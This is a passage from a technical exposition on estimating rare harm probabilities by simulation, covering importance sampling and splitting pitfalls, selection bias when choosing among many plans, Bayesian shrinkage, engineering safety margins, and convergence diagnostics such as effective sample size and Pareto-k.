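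The theorem still holds here, but its bounds are too loose to help. The upper bound on the error stays above 140% until the number of draws reaches about 11 million, because until then its second term includes all the harm in B. A planner who uses only the short form of the rule would stop far too early. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a similar case, in which the proposal draws uniformly from many points and one point holds about half of the target probability. The estimate does not settle until the draws far outnumber the points.

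The planner cannot compute D, because that requires knowing how harm is distributed. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that this makes the theory "possibly not very useful from a practical point of view."

### Estimating a smaller event

With too few draws, an importance sampler may accurately estimate the probability of a smaller event than the intended one. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study sums of n independent random steps, where the event is that the average step falls in some set A. The number of draws grows as e^(rn), so a larger r means more draws. They prove that the estimate approaches the probability of a smaller event A_r, which contains only the part of A that the sampler can reach with that many draws. If it can reach none of A, the estimate is zero. As r increases, A_r expands and the estimate rises towards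 the correct value.

Their main illustration is a random walk. Suppose it has 100 standard normal steps, and harm occurs if the average step is at least 0.475. The probability of harm is 1.02 in a million, the same as in the one-input example. A tilted sampler draws steps with mean θ instead of zero, and the best choice of θ is 0.475. The chance that a simulated n-step walk has an average near x falls off roughly as exp(−n(x − θ)²/2), so e^(rn) draws reach only averages within √(2r) of θ.

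If θ is too small, the sampler rarely produces a harmful walk. With θ = 0.1, only one walk in 11,300 is harmful, and 92% of batches of 1,000 walks give an estimate of zero. Most of the other batches give an estimate about ten times too high.

If θ is too large, nearly every walk is harmful, but the walks go too far. With θ = 0.9, the sampler mostly draws walks with averages near 0.9, while most harmful walks under the original distribution have averages just above 0.475. In a batch of 1,000 draws, r is 0.069, so the sampled averages extend down only to about 0.53. The probability of exceeding 0.53 is about 6 in 100 million, one sixteenth of the correct value. The theorem is accurate only for the exponent, and the actual median estimate is even lower, roughly one in 100 million.

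This second failure could easily mislead a planner who judges a sampler by how often it produces harm. At θ = 0.9, more than 99.99% of draws are harmful, compared with about half at θ = 0.475, but reaching a relative error of 10% takes 3.7 million draws instead of 540. The rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis works here because it gives about 18,000 draws, which correctly identifies 1,000 as too few. The problem is also easier to notice than a missing region B, because a single draw tends to supply most of the estimate.

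Choi and Glynn checked the theory on normal steps with a threshold of 0.8. For every tilt they tried, the estimates began to settle at about the predicted number of draws. With fewer draws, the samplers with too little tilt returned nothing and those with too much returned underestimates.

Giving the proposal the right mean is not enough either. In another experiment, the steps followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the event was an average above 1.3. An exponential proposal with mean 1.3 gave estimates close to the theoretical value. A normal proposal with the same mean and number of draws gave much lower estimates. Exponential steps are never negative, so any simulated walk with a negative step has weight zero. With a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1, about one normal step in ten is negative, and fewer than one 100-step walk in 25,000 has no negative steps.

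In the two-region example, the smaller event is region A. The planner gets a good estimate of the probability of A and treats it as the probability of harm.

A missing region does not always matter. Choi and Glynn also consider an event with two sides, where the average is either above a or below −2a. With the numbers above, this adds averages below −0.95 to the harm event. Their probability is about 10⁻²¹, so ignoring them barely changes the answer, and 540 draws centred on 0.475 still give an estimate within about 10% of the true value in most batches. But a draw that landed below −0.95 would have a weight of more than 10²⁴. Because the exact variance includes this possibility, the variance formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ draws for a relative error of 10%, which would make crude Monte Carlo look billions of times better.

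The true variance can therefore make an estimate look far less accurate than it is, while the variance computed from the draws can make it look far more accurate. Choi and Glynn propose another measure of accuracy, which depends on the number of draws. Li and colleagues exclude such cases from the variance analysis of their shifted-mean sampler by assuming that the most likely harmful point also dominates the variance. Their relative-entropy analysis does not need this assumption. When the assumption holds, both analyses give the same result for how quickly the required number of draws grows as the event becomes rarer.

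A planner cannot tell from the draws alone whether an unsampled region holds half the harm or a negligible share. To find out, the planner needs other information about how the plan can fail.

### Apparent bias in splitting

Splitting can give low estimates for a similar reason, even though it uses no importance weights. When the score favours one route to harm, runs on the other routes rarely survive the early levels.

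Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999), tested this on two queues in series, where each job joins the second after leaving the first. The rare event was the second queue reaching b jobs before the system emptied. They used the length of the second queue as the splitting score, which seems the natural choice. They also calculated the true probabilities numerically.

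| Bottleneck | b | True probability | Splitting estimate | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second queue | 100 | 1.05 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9.7 × 10⁻³¹ | 20% |
| First queue | 20 | 3.82 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% |
| First queue | 60 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 73% |
| First queue | 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³² | 188% |

When the first queue is the bottleneck, the second usually overflows only after a long backlog has built up in the first and then drained into it. But the levels selected runs in which the second queue was half full and the first almost empty. At b = 100, the estimate was too low by a factor of 40. At probabilities of a few in a million, the score did no visible harm, so a poorly matched score need not ruin an estimate in the range a planner cares about. In the worst cases, the large reported errors were also some warning.

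Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues showed in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (1998) that the splitting levels have to follow the most likely path to the rare event. Even then, splitting often falls short of the theoretical standard for efficiency.

In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015), Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues prove that a correctly coded splitting algorithm for processes that move in discrete time steps is unbiased for any score and any number of particles. Its estimates can still look biased for a very long time. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias", a term they trace to the 1998 work.

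They demonstrate it with a point that moves at random over a landscape with two valleys. The rare event is the point starting near one valley and reaching the other before it falls back. An upper and a lower channel connect the valleys. They ran the splitting method up to six million times with each of three scores, using 100 particles per run. In the rarest case for which they report full results, the probability was about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and paths through the upper channel accounted for roughly three quarters of it.

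When the score was the distance from the starting valley, about half of the successful runs used only the upper channel and half used only the lower. When the score was the horizontal position, only 0.04% of successful runs used the upper channel alone. Those runs gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 2,000 times the true value. The runs that used only the lower channel, about 99% of the total, averaged 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a third of the true value. Like region B, the upper channel holds much of the probability but appears in very few runs.

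With the third score, closeness to the target valley, the average depended heavily on a few runs. Over six million runs, the mean estimate was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving out the 1,000 largest estimates reduced it by a factor of 14, to 9.1 × 10⁻¹². A researcher who discarded those runs as outliers would have greatly underestimated the probability.

With fewer runs, the confidence intervals for different scores did not overlap, even though all three scores lead to the same expected value. The variance computed from the runs was far below the true variance, so the intervals were much too narrow. For an even rarer version of the event, the intervals still did not overlap after six million runs.

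A further experiment suggests that the cause is the number of routes rather than the rarity of the event. On a different landscape with a single route between the valleys, estimates from four scores fluctuated by similar amounts. When Bréhier and colleagues changed the landscape to have two symmetric routes, the horizontal position, the only score that treats the two routes differently, became much less reliable than the other three. They conclude that a good score should keep the relative likelihood of the routes roughly constant from one level to the next. The probability of reaching harm from the current state would be a good score, but a planner who knew it would not need to simulate. Using more particles per run also helps, because particles on both routes are then more likely to survive.

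Coding mistakes can add a real downward bias. In a simulation with discrete time steps, several particles can have the same highest score. An algorithm that removes one of them and keeps the rest needs extra steps to get past that score, and each step lowers the estimate. In a test by Bréhier and colleagues, this mistake halved an estimate of 3.6 in 10,000 and reduced an estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by a factor of nearly 100.

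Even with a perfect score and correct code, an estimate is somewhat more likely to be too low than too high. Bréhier and colleagues cite a limit for last-particle splitting in the ideal case, in which the estimate has the same lognormal error as in the thousand-plan example, with σ² equal to ln(1/p) divided by the number of particles. At one in a million, 14 particles give σ = 1, so about 69% of estimates are too low. With 1,390 particles, σ is 0.1 and about 52% are too low.

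## How choosing among many plans favours underestimates

A harm limit rejects plans with high estimates. If the estimates contain chance errors, many of the plans that remain passed only because chance made their estimates too low. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) treats passing a threshold and picking the option with the best estimate as separate selection effects. Every planner with a harm limit faces the first, but the second arises only if the planner also prefers plans that look safer.

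### How many unsafe plans pass

In the thousand-plan example, every plan is ten times over the limit L. Taking the logarithm of the estimate, p × exp(σZ − σ²/2), shows that a plan passes when

Z < a, where a = (ln(L/p) + σ²/2)/σ.

The chance of passing is therefore Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 1, a is −1.80 and the chance is 3.6%, so about 36 of the 1,000 plans pass.

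| σ | Relative error | Chance that a given plan passes | Expected passes in 1,000 | Chance that any plan passes | Lowest estimate is too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.0007% | 0.007 | 0.7% | 6 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.16% | 1.6 | 81% | 12 |
| 1 | 131% | 3.6% | 36 | practically 100% | 42 |
| 2 | 732% | 44% | 440 | practically 100% | 4,800 |

The chance of accepting an unsafe plan depends heavily on the relative error of the estimates. Cutting that error from 131% to 53% takes about six times as many runs per plan, and it reduces the chance from near certainty to less than 1%.

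Considering more plans raises the chance that at least one unsafe plan passes. With σ = 1, that chance is 31% for ten plans and 97% for a hundred. With σ = 0.5, a list of 1,000 plans is fairly safe, but the chance rises to 49% for 100,000 plans and 99.9% for a million. An automated search can easily produce that many candidates.

Plans closer to the limit pass much more often. A plan at twice the limit passes 42% of the time with σ = 1 and 13% with σ = 0.5.

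### The lowest estimate and the best reward

With σ = 1, the lowest of the 1,000 estimates is typically about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about 40 times below the true value. A planner who follows the rule and takes the most rewarding plan that passes gets a less extreme estimate. Since reward is unrelated to error in this example, the chosen plan is a random pick from the 36 that pass, and its estimate is typically 7.4 × 10⁻⁷, about 13 times too low.

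Picking the lowest estimate therefore gives the more misleading number, but it is often the safer policy when plans differ. Suppose 900 plans have a harm probability of one in ten million and the other 100 have one in 100,000, with σ = 1 for all of them. The lowest estimate practically always belongs to one of the 900 safe plans. Under the harm limit, about 898 safe plans and 3.6 unsafe ones pass, and the outcome depends on their rewards:

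- If reward is unrelated to harm, the planner picks an unsafe plan about 0.4% of the time.
- If the unsafe plans all have higher rewards, the planner picks one whenever any of them passes, which is 97% of the time.

Risk and reward often go together. A thinner beam costs less and breaks more easily, and a faster route leaves less time to stop.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make a related distinction between two losses that can arise when a firm runs an experiment and adopts the option with the best result. The first is the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value, and the second is regret, the gap between the winner's true value and that of the best option. In their simulations, no correction did best on all seven of their criteria, and they recommend the uncorrected estimates when the criterion is regret. A firm that only wants the best option can therefore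 tolerate some bias in its estimates, but a planner with a harm limit cannot, because the plan's true harm probability has to be below a fixed number.

### Zero estimates

Crude Monte Carlo often produces no harmful runs, which gives an estimate of zero. If the planner simulates each of the 1,000 plans 100,000 times, each plan has a 37% chance of producing no harmful run, so about 368 plans get an estimate of zero and pass. The rest fail because even one harmful run gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵.

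The relative error here is 100%, lower than the 131% in the lognormal case with σ = 1, yet ten times as many unsafe plans pass. The number that pass depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as the relative error.

Plans with zero estimates also can't be ranked by safety. They tie for safest whether their true probability of harm is one in a billion or one in 100,000, so the planner chooses among them by reward. The less a planner tests a plan, the more likely the plan is to get a zero. About 905 of the 1,000 plans get a zero with 10,000 runs each, but with a million runs each there is only a 4% chance that any does.

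*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) shows how this affects a realistic design problem. A distributor must choose supply capacities for 30 centres and knows demand only from 1,000 recorded observations. It picks the cheapest capacities that keep the estimated probability of a shortfall below a target. Deo and Murthy repeated the experiment 32 times at each target.

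With a target of one in 100,000, the true probability of a shortfall was about 3% (roughly 3,000 times the target) when demand had light tails and 0.4% (roughly 400 times the target) when it had heavy tails. With light tails, tightening the target below one in 2,000 made no difference, because a design with no shortfall in the 1,000 observations already met every stricter target.

The chosen designs also missed much looser targets. When the distributor allowed a shortfall probability of 20%, which corresponds to about 200 shortfalls in the data, the true probabilities were 27% and 23%. This gap arose because the search had picked capacities that happened to suit the recorded demands, not because the estimates were zero.

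### Plans with unequal errors

When some estimates are noisier than others, selection favours the plans with the noisiest estimates. Suppose 900 safe plans each have a harm probability of one in ten million and σ = 0.5, and 100 unsafe plans each have a harm probability of one in 100,000 and σ = 2. An unsafe plan has the lowest estimate about three quarters of the time, even though the unsafe plans are a hundred times more dangerous, so picking the lowest estimate is no longer the safer policy. Under the harm limit, about 44 of the 100 unsafe plans pass. If all 100 had σ = 0.5, practically none would.

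Unequal errors are common in rare-event simulation because a proposal that works well for one plan may work badly for another. Ideally, the planner would tune the proposal to the best plan, but finding that plan requires good estimates. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, call this the "curse of circularity". The usual remedy is to retune the sampler as the search moves from plan to plan. Lam and Meesena also note that rare-event probabilities can vary exponentially between decisions, so neighbouring plans may need quite different proposals.

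Systematic errors can also differ between plans. *Decision System Engineering* notes that the winning plan is then selected partly for its bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a statistical model that predicts past data very accurately on average and is badly wrong only for a treatment that rarely occurs in the data. An optimizer can exploit that error to find a spurious improvement. A low average error across all plans therefore does little to show that the chosen plan's estimate is accurate, because the search favours plans whose harm is underestimated.

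### Common random numbers

The planner can reduce the effect of chance by testing every plan on the same random inputs, a technique called common random numbers. If the sample happens to contain few storms, all the plans vulnerable to storms look too safe, and none of them gains an advantage over the others.

Smith and Winkler use a small example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, to explain why this helps. Two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate exceeds the true value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average error is zero.

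The same reasoning applies to the thousand-plan example with σ = 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the normal errors Z of any two plans.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that any unsafe plan passes | Lowest estimate is too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 100% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 21% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.6 |

The expected number of unsafe plans that pass is 36 in every row, because correlation does not change any single plan's chance of passing. Correlation makes the mistakes occur in the same searches, so with perfect correlation all 1,000 plans pass in 3.6% of searches and none pass in the rest. This is still a large improvement for a planner who carries out only one plan per search.

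Two plans' estimates can have a low correlation even when they use the same inputs. For crude Monte Carlo and two plans with the same small harm probability, the correlation is approximately the share of inputs causing harm under one plan that also cause harm under the other. If that share is 90%, the correlation is about 0.9. If one plan fails in storms and the other in heatwaves, the correlation is about zero, and common random numbers have no effect.

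A flexible search can also fit its plan to the sample, even when every plan is tested on the same one. Deo and Murthy tested all candidate designs on the same 1,000 demand observations, and the chosen designs still missed their targets by wide margins. With 30 capacities to adjust, the search could find a design that just covered the recorded demands.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The planner starts with a prior distribution of harm probabilities among plans of this kind and combines it with each estimate. The planner then treats a very low estimate as evidence partly of a safe plan and partly of a lucky sample.

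Suppose the logarithms of the true harm probabilities follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. For an estimate with lognormal error σ, the posterior mean of the harm probability is

E[p | p̂] = exp(μ + w(ln p̂ + σ²/2 − μ) + wσ²/2), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w is the share of variation in the log estimates that comes from real differences between plans. Noisier estimates make w smaller and move the result closer to the prior.

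Take a prior centred on 10⁻⁵ with τ = 1, and apply it to an estimate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with σ = 1:

1. Lognormal estimates are usually too low, so the term σ²/2 first raises the estimate to about 4 × 10⁻⁷.
2. Here w is one half, which puts the posterior median halfway between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ on the log scale, at 2 × 10⁻⁶.
3. The posterior is skewed towards high values, so its mean is higher, at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

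The estimate was a quarter of the limit, but the posterior mean is two and a half times the limit, so the plan fails. The posterior probability that the plan meets the limit is 17%.

If the prior and the error model are correct, the optimizer's curse disappears, because the posterior mean is then the average harm probability of all plans with that estimate. A search that uses only estimates and rewards cannot raise this average, provided the rewards carry no further information about harm. If riskier plans have higher rewards, the prior has to account for this, for example with a higher centre for more rewarding plans.

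When all plans have the same σ and the same prior, shrinkage changes which plans pass the limit but not their order. When σ differs between plans, shrinkage also changes the order, because it moves the noisiest estimates furthest towards the prior.

The correction also makes the planner reject most safe plans. In a list of 1,000 plans drawn from this prior, about 11 have a true harm probability below one in a million. If the planner uses the raw estimates with σ = 1, about 101 plans pass, but only about eight of them meet the limit, and the average harm probability of the 101 is nearly four times the limit. If the planner uses posterior means instead, a plan passes only if its raw estimate is below 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. Only about one list in seven contains such a plan, so the planner usually does nothing. Shrinkage stops the planner from accepting bad plans, but identifying the good ones requires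 better estimates. With σ = 0.5, about four plans per list pass.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so zero estimates need a different prior. One option for crude Monte Carlo is an exponential distribution for p with mean 10⁻⁵. After N runs without harm, the posterior mean is 1/(100,000 + N). A plan with no harm in 100,000 runs has a posterior mean of 5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of zero, and it needs more than 900,000 harmless runs to bring that mean below one in a million.

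### How far the answer depends on the prior

Ben-Haim accepts that the Bayesian method removes the curse but asks where the distributions should come from. This matters a great deal for rare harms, because an estimate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, with σ = 1, passes under some reasonable priors and fails under others.

| Centre of the prior | Spread τ | Posterior mean | Below one in a million? |
|---|---|---|---|
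| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 10 in a million | No |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 5.8 in a million | No |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 2.5 in a million | No |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 1.1 in a million | No |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 0.9 in a million | Yes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 8.1 in a million | No |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.8 in a million | Yes |

A planner who assumes a wide prior just because little is known about the plans gets almost no protection against underestimates. A wide prior implies that very safe plans are common, which makes a very low estimate believable.

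A hierarchical model estimates μ and τ from the estimates for all the plans together. The variance of the log estimates should be about τ² + σ², so any variance beyond σ² reflects real differences between plans. In the thousand-plan example with σ = 1, the log estimates have a standard deviation of about 1, which chance alone explains. The model therefore estimates τ to be close to zero and moves the lowest estimate almost all the way back to 10⁻⁵, the correct value. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that he and two co-authors had also proposed hierarchical Bayesian analysis for this problem, independently of Smith and Winkler.

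The method works only if the planner knows σ. In the two-region example, the relative error calculated from most batches is far below the true one. A hierarchical model that used the calculated figure would treat nearly all the variation between plans as real and barely shrink the harm estimates.

Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a version of shrinkage in simulations and at Meta. It reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. But they were correcting estimates for the winners of experiments, and the result may not carry over to estimates that depend on a few very rare draws.

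Besides a low posterior mean, a planner can require that an upper percentile of the harm probability stay below some limit. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, treat the failure probability itself as uncertain and say that engineers would typically look at its upper percentiles. In the example with τ = 1, the 95th percentile is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The posterior mean is the right number for predicting how often harm will occur over many such decisions, while capping an upper percentile limits the chance that any one plan is far worse than expected. Upper confidence bounds serve a similar purpose without a prior.

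### Evidence from engineering design

Engineers face the same problem when they estimate a material's strength from a limited number of specimens. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) tests several design methods on a hollow cylinder under tension. The designer knows how the load varies but has to estimate the mean and spread of the material's strength, and then chooses the thinnest wall that keeps the failure probability within a set limit. The study repeats this process 1,000 times for various numbers of specimens, with limits of one in 100 and one in ten million.

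The "plug-in" method treats the estimated mean and spread as exact. With many specimens, its average wall thickness approached the correct value, but an "unacceptable fraction" of individual designs were too weak. Whenever the specimens happened to be stronger or more uniform than the material as a whole, the designer made the wall too thin.

Underestimates matter much more when the target is strict. Suppose the designer underestimates the spread in strength by 10% and gets everything else right. An underestimate at least this large occurs in about 8% of samples of 100 specimens. With the study's figures for strength and load, the resulting design fails about 1.5 times as often as allowed when the limit is one in 100, but nine times as often when it is one in ten million.

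The second method followed US rules for commercial aircraft. The designer replaces the material's strength with a "basis value", a low figure that 99% of the material should exceed with a stated confidence, and multiplies the load by a safety factor of 1.5. These allowances made the cylinder heavier than the looser target required, yet missed the strict target by orders of magnitude. Testing more specimens does not solve this, because the basis value then approaches the strength that 99% of the material exceeds, whatever the reliability target. Even with unlimited specimens, the failure probability would be about seven in a million by the study's figures, some 70 times the strict target.

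The remedy that del Rosario and colleagues propose is a "precision margin", an extra allowance that depends on how uncertain the estimates are and shrinks to zero as data accumulate. They tested two forms:

- A *margin in limit* requires the strength to exceed the load by a certain amount. It made designs safer than the plug-in method did, but too many still missed the strict target.
- A *margin in probability* raises the required reliability itself. The designer sets the margin so that the finished design meets the original target with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

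In the cylinder example, the margin in probability achieved its stated confidence when calculated with the true material properties. With fewer than about 50 specimens and the strict target, it sometimes required a reliability above 100%, which no design could meet. The paper describes this as an advantage because it shows the designer that the data cannot support the target.

A practical version has to estimate the margin from the data. They tested one on a loaded beam with an allowed failure probability of 0.135% for excessive stress, using 100 specimens and 40 repetitions. The plug-in designs met the target on average, but the reported variation implies that nearly half of them missed it. Designs that used the estimated margin in probability had an average failure probability of 0.014%. They needed about 4% more material than the plug-in designs but were still 2.4% lighter than designs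 based on the basis value. This version relied on crude Monte Carlo, so the team could not run it at the strict target.

The study isolates one part of the selection effect. All the candidate walls share the same strength estimate, so their errors rise and fall together, as with common random numbers. The designs fail because the designer picks the thinnest wall that passes. If the plans had separate errors, the search would also favour those whose harm probability was underestimated by chance.

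Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026), in *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, study designs whose failure probability can be as low as one in 100 million. Each simulation takes a lot of computing time, so they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's output with a measure of uncertainty. They average every possible design's failure probability over this uncertainty and recommend the design with the lowest average. An untested input counts as a partial failure if its predicted output is uncertain, which avoids most zero estimates. They also use importance sampling and work with the logarithm of the failure probability.

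They compared their methods with existing ones 30 times on each of 12 test problems, which had two to 16 dimensions. Their main method, which chooses each new simulation by how much it should improve the final recommendation, was best or joint best on ten of the 12. To score the recommended designs, they recalculated each failure probability with the true test function and about a million sample points instead of relying on the estimates from the search.

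These results support choosing by posterior mean when simulations are scarce, but they do not measure the optimizer's curse. Buckingham and colleagues report the failure probabilities of the recommended designs without comparing them with the model's predictions. The final check also drew its points from the same widened normal distribution as the search, so it could miss some of the same failures.

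They also observe that a search reduces the most likely type of failure until others are equally likely. In a problem with d dimensions, they expect the best design to sit between d + 1 equally likely points of failure. This matters for any planner who minimises harm, because a proposal centred on a single harmful point may be good enough for an ordinary design but becomes less suitable as the search approaches the best one.

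## Checking an estimate with variance diagnostics

A planner can run several checks on an importance sampling estimate without running more simulations. Most of them use the contribution of each draw, zᵢ, which is the importance weight if the draw is harmful and zero if it is harmless. The estimate is the average of these contributions. If a few draws account for most of the estimate, another batch could easily give a very different number. The checks are good at finding this problem when the batch includes the large weights, but much weaker when it misses them.

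### Harmful draws and sample variance

The simplest check is to count the harmful draws. With crude Monte Carlo, fewer than 100 harmful draws means a relative error above 10%, so 100 is a natural warning threshold. With importance sampling, a low count is still a warning, but a high count is little evidence that the estimate is good, because a sampler shifted too far into the harmful region makes nearly every draw harmful and can still give a bad estimate.

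The sample variance takes the weights into account. It gives an apparent relative error of

r̂ = √(Σzᵢ²/(Σzᵢ)² − 1/N).

A planner who wants 10% accuracy would keep sampling until r̂ falls to 10%. Choi and Glynn warn that such a stopping rule can end the run too early. In the two-region example, region B holds half the harm but receives one draw in 100,000. Until a draw lands there, r̂ is 1/√N, which falls to 5% after 400 draws. If the planner stops once r̂ reaches 5%, 99.6% of runs end after about 400 draws, with an estimate of half the true value. The few runs that reach B by then typically continue for about 10 million draws.

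Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this weakness is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every target and proposal, by which the estimated variance has probably fallen below the tolerance. Since some problems need vastly more draws than others, a low estimated variance cannot show that an estimate has converged. The theorem is conceptual, because its upper limit on that sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. But they also give a practical example, reweighting the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, even where the actual error was large.

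### Effective sample size and the largest weight

The effective sample size is meant to be the number of draws from the target distribution that would give the same accuracy. The usual formula is 1/Σw̄ᵢ², where w̄ᵢ is a draw's weight divided by the sum of all the weights, including those of harmless draws. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the formula's derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* and find that the derivation drops any dependence on the quantity being estimated.

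The usual formula for effective sample size is almost useless for rare events because it depends only on the weights. Elvira and colleagues consider the case where the proposal equals the original distribution. Every weight is then 1, and the effective sample size is N, however rare the event. A million crude simulations of a one-in-a-million harm therefore have an effective sample size of one million but a relative error of 100%.

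The formula can also give a low effective sample size for a good proposal. In the one-input example with the mean shifted to 4.75, the expected effective sample size for large N is less than a billionth of N, yet 540 draws are enough for 10% accuracy. The effective sample size is so low because of enormous weights on harmless draws, which contribute nothing to the estimate.

Elvira and colleagues suggest a version that includes the quantity of interest. For a harm probability, it uses only the harmful draws:

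ESS_H = (Σzᵢ)²/Σzᵢ².

In the one-input example with 540 draws, ESS_H is about 84. It contains the same information as the sample variance, because r̂² = 1/ESS_H − 1/N, so a value below about 100 corresponds roughly to an apparent error above 10%. Like the sample variance, it cannot reveal an infinite variance, because it can never fall below 1.

A planner can also calculate the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight, Q = max zᵢ/Σzᵢ. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) lists the inverse of this share, computed from all the weights, as another version of the effective sample size. Since 1/ESS_H lies between Q² and Q, a share below 1% guarantees an apparent relative error below 10%. If the share is large, the planner can inspect the draw with the largest weight to see how the harm came about.

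### The Pareto-k diagnostic

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights in a batch to predict how much larger the weights could get. With S draws, the fit uses the largest 20% of the weights or the largest 3√S, whichever is fewer, so 10,000 draws supply 300 weights. A higher fitted shape parameter k means a heavier tail, and above 0.5 the distribution's variance is infinite.

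Their alarm level is the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S). This is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 from about 2,200 draws upwards. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the same threshold. It comes from a rule of thumb that a reliable estimate needs about 10^(1/(1−k)) draws:

| k | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 2,200 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 |
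| 0.9 | 10 billion |

These figures apply to smoothed estimates, in which Vehtari and colleagues replace the largest weights with values from the fitted curve. Much like capping the weights, smoothing reduces the variance but introduces bias, and capping the weights of harmful draws biases a harm estimate downwards. A planner who doesn't smooth should treat 0.5 as the alarm level. The planner should also fit the curve to the contributions zᵢ, for the same reason as with the effective sample size.

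The diagnostic works well when the weights get steadily worse. Vehtari and colleagues sampled a normal distribution from a heavier-tailed proposal, using 10,000 draws in 1 to 1,024 dimensions. The weights were always bounded, so their variance was finite, but in 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had weights noticeably above zero. The estimated k rose above 0.7 as the number of dimensions grew, correctly indicating that 10,000 draws were too few.

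The k diagnostic works less well when draws rarely reach the heavy part of the tail. The cross-entropy proposal for the normal-tail example, with mean 4.95 and standard deviation 0.19, has a true k of 0.96. But only about one draw in 750 has a greater weight than the draws just above the harm threshold, and about half of all batches of 500 contain no such draw. In those batches, the fitted curve describes inputs near the threshold instead of the distant tail, ESS_H is about 300, and the apparent relative error is about 4%. Missing the heavy tail matters little here because the missing inputs account for less than 2% of the harm.

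The diagnostic can miss a separate region that holds much of the probability. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) calls it "local" and gives the example of a target with two isolated peaks, holding 80% and 20% of the probability. If the proposal matches one peak exactly, every weight is the same and k is 0, even though the other peak is missing. The paper adds that in problems with many variables, a missing peak usually distorts the weights enough for k to reveal it. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a thick tail can look thin, but report that they have not seen this in their simulations and applications, except with very small samples. Their experience may not carry over to plans that can cause harm in several unrelated ways.

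### Averaging the largest share over repeated runs

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose replacing the variance with q_N, the average of the largest-weight share Q over many independent batches of N draws. They suggest treating N as large enough if q_N is below a threshold such as 0.01. Since Q always lies between 0 and 1, averaging it over repeated batches avoids the extreme swings that affect the sample variance.

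In the coin example, they estimated q_N from 500 batches at each sample size, and it correctly showed that small samples had not converged. They also applied it to Donald Knuth's method for counting paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid without crossing themselves. With 31 repetitions, q_N was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws, small at around 10,000 and tiny at 100,000.

They prove that q_N is small if the estimate has converged, so a high value is good reason to distrust the estimate. They support the converse, that a small q_N implies convergence, with a heuristic argument and a partial proof for one class of models, but it fails in their own example with one rarely drawn, heavily weighted point.

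The two-region example is another. With 500 draws per batch, q_N is 0.9%, so the proposal passes even though 99.5% of batches miss B. With 10,000 draws, q_N is 8.5% and the proposal fails, as it should. But the planner has to estimate q_N, and ten batches of 10,000 have a 37% chance of all missing B, in which case the estimate is 0.02%. Repeating batches helps only by adding draws, so a single batch of 100,000 would be just as likely to find B.

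### Checks for splitting

Splitting gives every surviving run the same weight, so the usual effective sample size has nothing to measure. Elvira and colleagues note that it returns to N after a copying step even if the algorithm has copied a single particle N times. Planners therefore need other checks:

- **Spread across repeats.** The planner runs the whole algorithm R times and divides the standard deviation of the R estimates by their mean and by √R. This gives the relative error of the combined estimate, including the effect of copies that resemble their parents. A value above 10% calls for more runs.
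- **Ancestry.** The planner counts how many of the original runs have descendants among the final harmful ones. Suppose subset simulation uses 1,000 runs per level and ends with 100 harmful runs after six levels. If success at each level did not depend on ancestry, those 100 would trace back to roughly 30 original runs. A count of two or three would mean that the estimate depends heavily on a few early successes.
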